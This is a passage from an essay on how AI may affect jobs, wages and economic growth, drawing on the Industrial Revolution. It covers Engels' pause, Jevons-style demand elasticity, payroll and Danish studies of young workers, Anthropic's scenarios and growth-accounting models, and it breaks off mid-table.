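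National averages can also hide a ruined trade. If a trade with 4% of all workers loses half its pay while everyone else gains 3%, average pay still rises by about 1%, assuming everyone earned the same to begin with. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of British workers even in 1851. New work was also appearing elsewhere. Crafts cites estimates that the number of lower-middle-class families grew from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. Former handloom weavers probably headed few of those families.

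### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that British industrialists were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) uses his name for the decades when output per worker rose much faster than wages. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%.

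Allen's explanation is that the new technology made capital scarce. Factories and machines offered large returns, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists invested much of their profits in more factories and machines. Once they had built up the capital the technology required, wages began to grow as fast as output.

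Crafts doubts that the gap was so large. He corrects Allen's 46% to 39%, and newer estimates of national output also give a rise of about 38%. He also argues that researchers have to measure wages in two ways. To see how well workers lived, they should compare wages with the prices of what workers bought, such as food and rent. To see how workers and employers divided the proceeds, they should compare wages with the prices of what the country produced. The two measures diverged as manufactured goods such as cotton cloth, much of it for export, became cheaper. Crafts's figures, with 1770 as 100, are:

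| Year | Output per worker | Wages, at the prices workers paid | Wages, at the prices of British output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

Living standards fell behind output, especially between 1820 and 1840, but had nearly caught up by 1850. Wages adjusted for the prices of British output kept pace much better. Labor's share of national income is proportional to those wages divided by output per worker, so it rose slightly by Crafts's estimates, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, while it fell to 44% by Allen's. The share going to profits grew in both sets of estimates. In Crafts's, this came at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% in 1770 to under 9% in 1860.

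The choice of wage data matters as much as the choice of prices. Crafts notes that two other recent series show real wages rising by 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840. The first rise nearly matches the growth of output per worker, so the pause almost disappears, and the second exceeds it, so the pause disappears entirely. In 2021 Crafts concluded that the Industrial Revolution is not a model for a technology that seriously harms workers' living standards in general, though he accepts that it devastated the handloom weavers.

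Other researchers think that population growth held wages down and that industrialization kept them from falling. Britain's population grew by about 0.4% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.1% a year over the next fifty years. More people had to live off the same land, so each additional worker added less output. Crafts and Mills (2022), in *Considering the Counterfactual*, calculate that the economy could support population growth of 0.4% a year without a fall in wages before 1760, and 1.5% afterwards. Crafts estimates that under pre-industrial conditions, population growth so far above the sustainable rate would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820. Instead they rose by 12%.

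*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) also attributes the pause to population, using a model of how wages and population affect each other. It rejects the idea that capital took most of the gains. But its main wage series, for unskilled building workers, is flat in the eighteenth century and rises sharply after 1800, while Allen's series shows no growth between 1800 and 1830. The two studies are therefore partly explaining different decades. Population growth could explain slow wage growth before 1800, but that would not settle what happened afterwards.

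The likelihood that AI will bring a similar pause in wage growth depends on what caused the first one. If the cause was rapid population growth, rich countries whose workforces are hardly growing have less reason to expect another pause, unless AI in effect adds millions of workers. If Allen is right, a surge in demand for data centres and chips could cause one, with profits rising first and wages following once investment has caught up. The pause he describes began in 1800 and lasted about 30 years, which is most of a working life.

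## Predicting what AI does to cognitive jobs and wages

In March 2026, Annie Lowrey asked in *The Atlantic* whether workers were coal or horses. DeLong answered that many occupations may resemble coal at first and horses later. To use that answer, a forecaster has to estimate how much employment will grow in the coal phase and recognize when that phase is ending.

### Jevons and the efficient engine

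In *The Coal Question*, an 1865 book about whether Britain would run out of coal, the economist William Stanley Jevons expected engines that burned less fuel to make the supply run out faster. Northeastern University's *What is Jevons Paradox?* explains that cheaper fuel would lead businesses to build more engines, which together would burn more coal. Newport, in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*, notes that coal use did rise, although new mining techniques averted the shortage.

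By DeLong's figures, the best steam engines turned about 2% of their fuel's heat into work in 1800 and 10% by 1850, so they needed a fifth as much coal for the same work. But Britain's steam capacity grew nearly 50-fold between 1800 and 1870. Even if every engine had become five times as efficient and run for the same hours, they would together have burned about ten times as much coal in 1870 as in 1800. Efficiency does not explain all of the growth in capacity, because population, incomes and the railways were growing too.

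### The elasticity test

The same reasoning applies to workers if we put hours of work in the place of tons of coal. Suppose AI multiplies output per hour by *A*, and the price of the product falls in step, to 1/*A* of its old level. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. Customers then buy *A*^ε times as much. Dividing by output per hour gives the change in hours worked:

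new hours / old hours = *A*^(ε − 1)

If AI doubles output per hour, the results are:

| Elasticity of demand | Quantity sold | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 1.41 times as many |

Slok's prediction of more lawyers, accountants and consultants therefore depends on elasticity being above 1 in each profession. Fortune reports the prediction under the name "Jevons employment effect".

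For hours worked to grow, the price elasticity of demand usually has to be well above 1, because prices rarely fall in proportion to productivity gains. Suppose wages make up half the price of a product and other costs don't change. Doubling output per hour then lowers the price by only 25%. At an elasticity of 1.5, unit sales rise by 54% and hours fall by 23%. Hours would grow only if elasticity were above 2.4. If the firm keeps part of the saving as profit, the threshold is higher.

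Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. DeLong points out that nobody can spend an ever-larger share of their income on one thing. At a constant elasticity of 1.5, a product that starts at 1% of people's spending would reach about 90% after productivity had doubled 13 times, so demand has to become less elastic long before then. Lighting is one guide to where elasticity might settle. Between 1900 and 1950, light in Britain became about 28 times cheaper and people used about 23 times as much, which implies an elasticity just under 1. Incomes also rose, so the true figure was probably lower.

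### When the work no longer needs a person

Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) contrasts automatic exchanges, which replaced telephone switchboard operators outright, with the internet, which saved the blog's author the walk to the library stacks to look up cited articles. The author now checks many more of them. The elasticity test works for checking articles, because each one still takes some of the author's time, but it fails for switchboards, because the machine does the whole job and employment stays at zero however many calls people make. Horses were in the same position, since tractors supplied all the growth in pulling power on American farms.

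A job can switch abruptly from one case to the other. Suppose a report takes ten equally long steps, AI takes over one step at a time at almost no cost, and the price falls in proportion to the human time required. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, hours worked are 1.41 times their old level after AI takes over five steps and 3.16 times after nine, but fall to zero after the tenth. Employment peaks just before it collapses, as in the handloom weavers' boom, so growth in an occupation does not necessarily mean its jobs are safe.

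### Telling the cases apart in software

DeLong calls programming a Jevons story so far. The first computer workers flipped switches and set dials, and later ones wrote in Fortran, then C, then JavaScript. Each new tool made useful software cheaper and increased demand for people who could produce it. DeLong expects people to direct AI coding assistants in the same way and to step in when the output is "garbage, as it always is". That overstates how often AI now fails, since the best public models complete about half of METR's checkable tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours.

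Output per programmer can't show which case applies. A firm's ten programmers might deliver 100 features a year before it adopts AI and 300 a year after. Each feature might still need a programmer but take a third as much of their time as before, or the programmers might still write 100 features the old way while AI delivers the other 200 alone. In both cases, output per programmer has tripled and nobody has lost a job.

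If the firm wants another 30 features, it has to hire one more programmer in the first case but only pay for more computing in the second. A forecaster should therefore measure how many human hours each additional accepted feature takes, and whether that number is approaching zero. Hiring may also depend on experience. If AI can write code but not decide what to build, a firm that wants more features may hire an experienced engineer and no beginners.

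### Young workers on American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for early effects of AI in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

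Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds employed in the two job groups most exposed to AI fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Young employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. Earlier versions of the study highlighted figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a different method, so they don't belong in the same series.

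Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the workforce, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among those workers amounts to at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, too small to stand out in national employment figures.

Firms reduced the employment of young workers mainly by hiring less. Young workers already in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or be dismissed. Farmers similarly kept their existing horses while breeders raised fewer foals. The fall in employment was also concentrated in occupations where people tended to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's model Claude. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with about 10% lower employment among young workers. Using Claude as a helper had no clear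 association with young workers' employment, and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing some workers and complementing others.

Before adjustments, employment among young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this gap. They found that interest rates explained almost none of it, but education might explain a good deal. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. The 18-point figure is the better estimate if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, and the 9-point figure is better if graduates were struggling for some other reason.

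The pandemic also makes the decline harder to interpret. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed fifth by mid-2020 and has since lost about 30. A return to normal could explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap because it has too many large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the top and bottom fifths grew by 13 points in the payroll data but by only 2 in a large government survey, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

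### Chatbot users in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) identified which people and workplaces had actually adopted AI by surveying 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared adopters with similar people who had not adopted AI, before and after chatbots arrived.

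By December 2024, chatbots had barely changed adopters' average earnings or hours. The estimates rule out an effect larger than 2%. Even daily users and people who reported large time savings had no measurable gain in pay, and there was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations studied.

The work itself had changed more. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, and the share was 17% where employers promoted its use. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks. Users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Too few users changed occupation to raise average earnings, and some might have moved up without AI.

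### Why the studies disagree

The American and Danish studies both found that early-career employment had fallen in occupations exposed to AI. They differ mostly on whether AI caused the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard found that it had been no faster at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

Hiring in Denmark did not fall more at firms that use AI, which counts against AI as the main cause there. But this comparison could miss some of AI's effects. A firm that has not adopted AI may still hire fewer beginners because it expects to need fewer soon, or because it is losing customers to a competitor that uses AI. Firms that adopted AI may also have already been growing faster. The American method includes all these effects but can't separate them from anything else that has hurt young graduates.

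Timing explains only part of the difference. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most workers used AI as a helper, while the American data run to June 2026, by which time agents could complete much longer tasks alone. But a sizeable American gap had already appeared by 2024.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite other 2026 studies with mixed results. Tucker found similar raw patterns by age and industry in US government records, and Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. But Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they adjusted for remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried a similar adjustment on the payroll data, and the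 link remained. In their review for the Federal Reserve, Carollo and colleagues judge the labor market effects small and somewhat mixed so far, with some effect on early-career workers.

AI is probably one reason firms are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, but nobody has established how much of the 19% gap it accounts for. Forecasts that attribute the whole gap to AI and extrapolate it will probably predict too many job losses. The Danish averages are weak evidence about agents that work alone, so forecasts that rely on them may predict too few.

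### Why pay has moved less than hiring

In the payroll data, base salaries changed similarly in jobs more and less exposed to AI. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so some changes in pay could be missing.

Even complete records might show little change in average pay, because AI could raise pay in some jobs and lower it in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that the effect depends on which part of a job a machine takes over. If AI does a bookkeeper's routine data entry, the remaining work requires more expertise, so there may be fewer bookkeepers but each may earn more. If AI makes the difficult judgments instead, more people can do the job and pay may fall. Firms are also slow to change salaries, so hiring may respond first.

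Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if firms employ fewer low-paid people. After ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for software developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference had narrowed by 2026. AI may have made the young developers more valuable, or firms may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid ones. Forecasters should therefore compare the pay of new hires with similar skills rather than rely on an occupation's average.

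### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calculate what different assumptions about AI would mean for American jobs, pay and growth by January 2030. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. The main assumptions and results are:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
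| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that use in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Economic growth in the year to January 2030** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
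| **Unemployment, cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| **Cognitive wages, compared with no AI** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Other wages, compared with no AI** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's tasks done with AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30%. Korinek and colleagues then divide workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62% of American workers. In the model, AI can't do the tasks of any other occupation, such as construction or care work. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers, and those who lose their jobs have to look for work in the other group. Unemployment rises when workers lose jobs faster than they find new ones.

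The model includes both a coal case, in which AI helps workers, and a horse case, in which AI replaces them. In the coal case, demand for the task has an elasticity of 0.5, so doubling productivity leaves 71% of the hours, as in the elasticity test, before counting the extra demand from a richer economy. In the horse case, all the hours disappear. The extreme scenario is almost entirely replacement, creates no new human tasks, and makes it harder for displaced workers to change occupation. Some estimates of the elasticity are below 1 and others are above it, so a forecaster who expects a strong Jevons effect should try a higher value.

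The 18% unemployment figure also depends on how fast wages fall, so a forecast of unemployment needs to include a forecast of wages. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive wages move halfway each year to the level at which everyone could find work. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, cognitive unemployment would be 2.6%, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages hardly adjusted, they would be 3% higher than without AI, but cognitive unemployment would reach 24%.

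Wages also depend on investment. In the extreme scenario, average wages across both groups are 9.7% higher than without AI. They would be 9% lower if investors were slow to supply the extra capital, and 30% higher if investors supplied as much as firms wanted at the usual return.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI doing about 1.4% of tasks. To reach 4%, 12% or 30% by 2030, that share would have to grow about 3-fold, 9-fold or 21-fold in three and a half years. In a survey, the share of work hours in which Americans use AI grew by 54% in the 21 months to spring 2026. The same pace over three and a half years, which is two such periods, would give growth of about 2.4-fold (1.54 × 1.54), slightly short of even the modest scenario. But the survey could miss work that firms hand entirely to agents, which matters most in the extreme scenario.

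Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Other economic shocks could hide the early signs, and the scenarios diverge mostly after 2027. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is an online version of the model where readers can enter their own assumptions. When Korinek and colleagues entered the answers of a representative sample of American adults, the median results were close to the "substantial" scenario.

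### Coyle's objection about demand

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects that such scenarios are based on what AI can produce, not on what people will want from it. She argues that growth comes from meeting needs that people still have. A monastic scribe who saw the first printing press in 1450 might have expected printing to drive the economy. Within 50 years, presses were producing millions of books a year, and scribes had lost their work. Yet printing is now only about 0.5% of the British economy, and electricity generation about 2%. Once something becomes cheap and plentiful, people spend more of their money on other things.

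The model allows for part of this. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending on a task shrinks as a share of the economy when the task gets cheaper, as Coyle describes. But Korinek and colleagues don't ask whether people will want everything a much more productive economy could make. If AI mainly produces more reports, advertisements and software that few people value, growth could fall well short of 15% a year even if AI can do all the tasks in the extreme scenario.

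Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model also omits the further job losses that can follow when people who lose their jobs spend less. A laid-off manager, for example, may stop eating out, and the restaurant may then lay off a waiter. The extreme scenario could therefore understate unemployment, as well as overstate growth for the reason Coyle gives.

Coyle expects value to shift towards human relationships, trust and handmade things. Care work may be one source of such jobs. In the passage DeLong quotes, Lowrey notes that home health aide is already the most common job in the San Francisco Bay Area, the centre of the AI industry. In the extreme scenario, wages in the group that includes these aides are a third higher than without AI, because demand for their work grows and few displaced office workers move into it. DeLong is less sure that such jobs will be good ones. As farming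 needed fewer people, they always found other work, but not always with decent pay or security. The predicted wage rise would also be smaller if displaced workers retrained quickly, or if robots began to do physical work, a possibility that Korinek and colleagues leave out.

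## Estimating the effect on economic growth

Crafts estimates that steam engines added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Economists also conclude that, in the same decades, coal was freeing Britain from a shortage of land that had limited its economy for centuries. A forecaster who starts from Crafts's estimate will expect AI to add little to growth, while one who starts from coal's effect on the land shortage may expect growth to become several times faster.

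### Steam, electricity and computers in the growth accounts

Growth accounting divides a country's economic growth among its inputs, such as labor, buildings and particular kinds of machines. An input's contribution is its growth rate multiplied by its share of national income. If steam engines earn 1% of national income and their total power grows by 5%, they add 0.05 percentage points to growth. The reasoning is that firms keep buying an input until one more unit is worth only what it costs, so the price shows how much that unit adds to output.

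Crafts also counted the money that users saved as steam power became cheaper:

growth from steam = (steam's income share × growth in steam power per worker) + saving from cheaper steam power

From 1800 to 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.016 percentage points a year. Crafts assumes no further savings from cheaper power, because the cost of steam power hardly changed.

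The saving had a larger effect on growth later. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the lower cost saved users nearly £38 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

Crafts's estimates for steam (including railways), electricity and computers are:

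| Technology | Period | Points added to growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 | 0.98 |
| Computers and communications, United States | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
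| Computers and communications, United States | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Computers and communications, United States | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

The figure for electricity in the 1920s includes 0.7 points for the gains from reorganizing factories around unit drive. Without them, electricity would have added only about 0.3 points, according to Crafts. The table leaves out similar gains from steam and computers because nobody has measured them well enough. Crafts estimates that for steam before 1860 they could have added at most about 0.22 points a year, which would still leave steam behind computers. Part of that lead exists because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which adds as much as 0.2 points to the computer figures. Nobody has made the same adjustment for steam engines.

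These accounts measure what the investment in steam contributed, but not how much slower growth would have been without it, which Crafts calls a much harder question. Without steam engines, investors might have put the money into water wheels and canals and lost little, or they might have built far fewer mills.

### The same arithmetic for AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu used cost shares in the same way in a 2024 forecast for AI, multiplying the share of the economy's costs that AI would affect by the average saving. For example, a 15% saving on 5% of all costs raises productivity by 0.75%, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Acemoglu's forecast was also below 0.1 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points a year instead.

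Surveys now allow a rough update. American workers reported in spring 2026 that AI saved them 2.2% of their working hours. Labor receives about 58% of income in American private business, so if workers used all the saved time to produce more, output would be about 1.3% higher. That is a little under 0.4 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release. The estimate is 0.2 points a year if we count only the increase since late 2024, when workers reported saving 1.6% of their hours.

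Both results are above Acemoglu's forecast and below Aghion and Bunel's. They could be too high, because some workers use the time they save to rest and firms have to pay for the AI. They could also be too low, because the survey doesn't cover work that firms hand entirely to agents. Official figures may show a smaller productivity gain than either result while firms are still spending on reorganization, as in the J-curve.

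This kind of estimate works best for small changes because it values an hour of saved work at today's wage. That is reasonable when AI saves 2% of hours. If AI could do half of all work, wages, prices and the value of the remaining work would all change, and today's cost shares would no longer be a good guide.

### Coal as a substitute for land

In an article for VoxEU, Wrigley points out that smelting Britain's mid-nineteenth-century iron output with charcoal instead of coal would have required woodland covering the whole of Britain. Growth accountants value coal at its price, which is a poor guide to the cost of replacing it with wood, because Britain didn't have the land to grow enough trees.

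Britain could also save land by importing goods that took a lot of land to produce. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz suggested that such imports may have relieved the land shortage more than coal did in the first decades of the nineteenth century. *Trade and Overcoming Land Constraints in British Industrialization* finds that coal generally saved more land than imports did. Britain's exports took more land to produce than its imports, except in the early nineteenth century, when it bought large amounts of North American potash.

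Bouscasse and colleagues estimated how much land held back the English economy from 1250 to 1870. In their model, output *Y* depends on land *Z*, capital *K*, labor *L* and productivity *A*:

*Y* = *A* × *Z*^α × *K*^β × *L*^(1 − α − β)

The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when land grows by 1%. England's land could not grow, so a larger α means extra people and tools add less to output.

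They used the Black Death to estimate α for the centuries before industry. Plague killed a large part of the population in the 1340s, and by the 1360s wages had risen because each survivor had more land to work. The size of that rise relative to the fall in population shows how tightly land limited output. For the years after 1760, they used land rents. Population and capital were growing fast, which should have pushed rents up sharply if the economy still needed land as much. Rents rose only modestly, so land must have become less important.

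Their estimate of α falls from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. If the country doubles its workers and capital with no improvement in productivity, output rises by only 38% when α is 0.54, so each worker produces much less than before. When α is 0.29, output rises by 64%.

The fall in α changes the usual account of the Industrial Revolution because it reduces the productivity growth needed to explain why wages rose in the early nineteenth century while the population was growing so fast. Bouscasse and colleagues need productivity growth of 16% a decade if they hold α at its old value, but only 5% if they let it fall. Productivity growth also raises wages more in the long run when α is smaller. In a version of the model that allows days worked to change, productivity growth of 6% a decade eventually raises wages fourfold with the pre-industrial α and 19-fold with the α of 1860.

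The energy record fits this explanation. Between 1700 and 1850, energy consumption in England and Wales rose 11-fold, while consumption of non-coal energy rose only 72%. But Bouscasse and colleagues credit mainly the steam engine, which is hard to accept for the early decades because Britain still had more than three times as much water power as steam power in 1800. Much of the early relief must have come from coal burned for heat, from trade, or from people moving out of farming. The model does not include coal as a separate input, so it cannot distinguish between these causes.

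Crafts's small figure for steam and the large release of land can therefore both be right. Growth accountants also attribute the extra output from more workers and mills to those inputs. Bouscasse and colleagues explain why the country could add so many of them without running short of land.

### Human labor in the place of land

People are now the hardest input to expand. A country can build a factory in two years but needs about twenty to raise and educate a worker. If AI reduces the economy's need for human labor, as coal reduced its need for land, extra machines will add more to output than they do today, and growth could speed up even if no machine improves.

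The comparison with coal depends on how much labor AI itself needs. Coal reduced the need for land because a mine takes up very little land for the energy it supplies. If coal had needed as much land as the forests it replaced, switching to it would have freed no land. AI needs the labor of people who design and make chips, build data centres and power stations, write applications and check results.

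If $40 of every $100 spent on AI ends up as wages somewhere in the supply chain, a tenfold expansion with the same methods will need ten times as many workers, and AI companies will have to compete with other employers for them. If only $2 goes to wages, the supply chain will need only half as many workers after a tenfold expansion as it employs today in the $40 case. Forecasters therefore need to know both AI's share of the economy and the share of AI spending that goes to labor at every stage of supply. The labor share can be estimated industry by industry from current data, without predicting what future models will be able to do, but there does not yet seem to be a good estimate.

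Labor may also be harder to replace than land was. People used most land for a few purposes, such as growing food, fodder and fuel, and coal was a good substitute for the fuel. Labor is used for many more tasks, from surgery to plumbing. An AI that replaces programmers would relieve a shortage of nurses only by giving some programmers a reason to retrain.

### Why small cost shares can mislead

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, an input loses value quickly as it becomes abundant, because the other inputs limit output. The input gains value just as quickly when it becomes scarce.

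Take an input that makes up a share *s* of costs, and suppose the economy gets *x* times as much of it while everything else stays the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, output becomes

1 / (*s*/*x* + 1 − *s*)

times its old level. For an input with a 5% cost share, the results differ greatly from a simple calculation with cost shares:

| Change in the input | Output, multiplying by the cost share | Output, with an elasticity of 0.5 |
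|---|---|---|
| It doubles | +5% | +2.6% |
| It falls by 90% | −4.5% | −31% |
| It becomes unlimited | Rises without limit | +5.3% |

An input's cost share overstates the benefit of having more of it when it is already plentiful, and greatly understates the damage from losing it. An economist who judges coal by its cost share in 1870, when it was cheap, will therefore underestimate how much coal had contributed to the country's economy since 1700.

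Energy economists have argued for decades about how much energy contributes to growth, because it usually accounts for less than a tenth of costs. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr gave useful work a much larger weight than its cost share and found that it could account for most of the American growth before the 1970s that capital and labor did not explain. One objection is that countries buy more energy as they get richer, so energy use and output would rise together even if energy caused little of the growth. David Stern and Astrid Kander used a long Swedish record and a model in which other inputs cannot easily replace energy. They found that energy contributed a great deal to growth while it was scarce and much less once it was abundant.

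Their result helps explain why a single weight for energy does not suit every period. It also shows which cost share to use for AI. Multiplying AI's current share of the economy, which is still small, by AI's growth rate gives the value of slightly more AI of the present kind. But if AI becomes a good substitute for human thinking, the calculation should start from the share that employers now pay people to think, which is many times larger.

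### Physical action and instructions

The economist Jakub Growiec treats production as a combination of physical action and instructions. A loom, for example, needs something to move its threads and something to determine which thread moves when. Muscles or engines can supply the action, and brains or computers the instructions. AI multiplies the supply of instructions, much as coal and oil multiplied the supply of physical action.

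Suppose physical action and cognition have equal weights and the elasticity between them is 0.5. The formula then becomes 1 / (0.5/*P* + 0.5/*C*), where *P* and *C* are physical action and cognition as multiples of their present levels:

| Physical action | Cognition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.98 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2 |
| 2 | Unlimited | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Increasing cognition tenfold raises output by 82%, but a second tenfold increase raises it by only another 9%. After that, nearly all further growth must come from more physical action. An economy with plenty of AI would therefore gain a lot from more robots, vehicles and power stations. AI could help design and operate them, but firms would still have to build them, so growth would depend on how fast factories can expand.

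The result also depends on how separate the two inputs are. Better instructions can get more out of existing machines, for example by sending a half-empty truck on a better route. If that is often possible, the elasticity is higher than 0.5 and the limit is looser.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti extend this reasoning to an economy with many tasks. Every task is necessary, so the scarcest ones limit the rest, like weak links in a chain. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

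Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks without limit while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. If those tasks now make up a share *s* of costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output becomes

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

times its old level. For four values of *s*, that gives:

| Share of costs automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
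|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3 and assume that cognitive work earns about a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by only 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also reports 19%, citing Jones's essay, but for AI replacing half of all inputs. The formula gives that result only with a lower elasticity, about 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple output even if it earned only a third of GDP. A forecaster's choice of elasticity can therefore matter more than any detail about AI models.

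The 19% estimate also assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and doubled the labor there, while capital stayed the same, the gain would be 48%. It would rise further once firms had built more machines for those jobs, so the formula gives only the immediate effect.

Jones and Tonetti also used the model to explain American growth since 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. Most growth came from moving tasks from people to machines, which were improving faster. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023, even if machines had still improved as fast as they did. This supports the idea that AI will affect growth mainly by taking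 over more tasks, and only partly by getting better at the tasks it already does.

The estimate rests on weak data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the important tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

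### The case for explosive growth

Weak links limit growth only while some necessary tasks still need people. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whom Jones and Tonetti cite, argue that growth could become explosive, meaning many times faster than today's, if AI could do nearly all human work. Firms could then use part of their output to make more AI workers, which would increase output and let firms make still more. Human labor can't expand this way because richer countries don't have proportionally more children.

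In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital is worth 2.5 times yearly output, firms invest 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Each dollar of capital therefore produces 40 cents a year, and capital grows by 3% a year (0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05). With these figures, if machines could do every task and better designs doubled the output from each dollar of capital to 80 cents, capital would grow by 11% a year. Doubling it again to $1.60 would raise capital growth to 27%. Today the same improvements would have a much smaller effect, because the extra machines would soon need more people to work with them.

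Research could strengthen this effect. Crafts argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention that sped up technological progress in the long run, rather than fast productivity growth in its early decades. If AI can do research, more output pays for more research, which produces better machines and more output. Jones and Tonetti include this feedback in their forecasts and consider two cases:

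| | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
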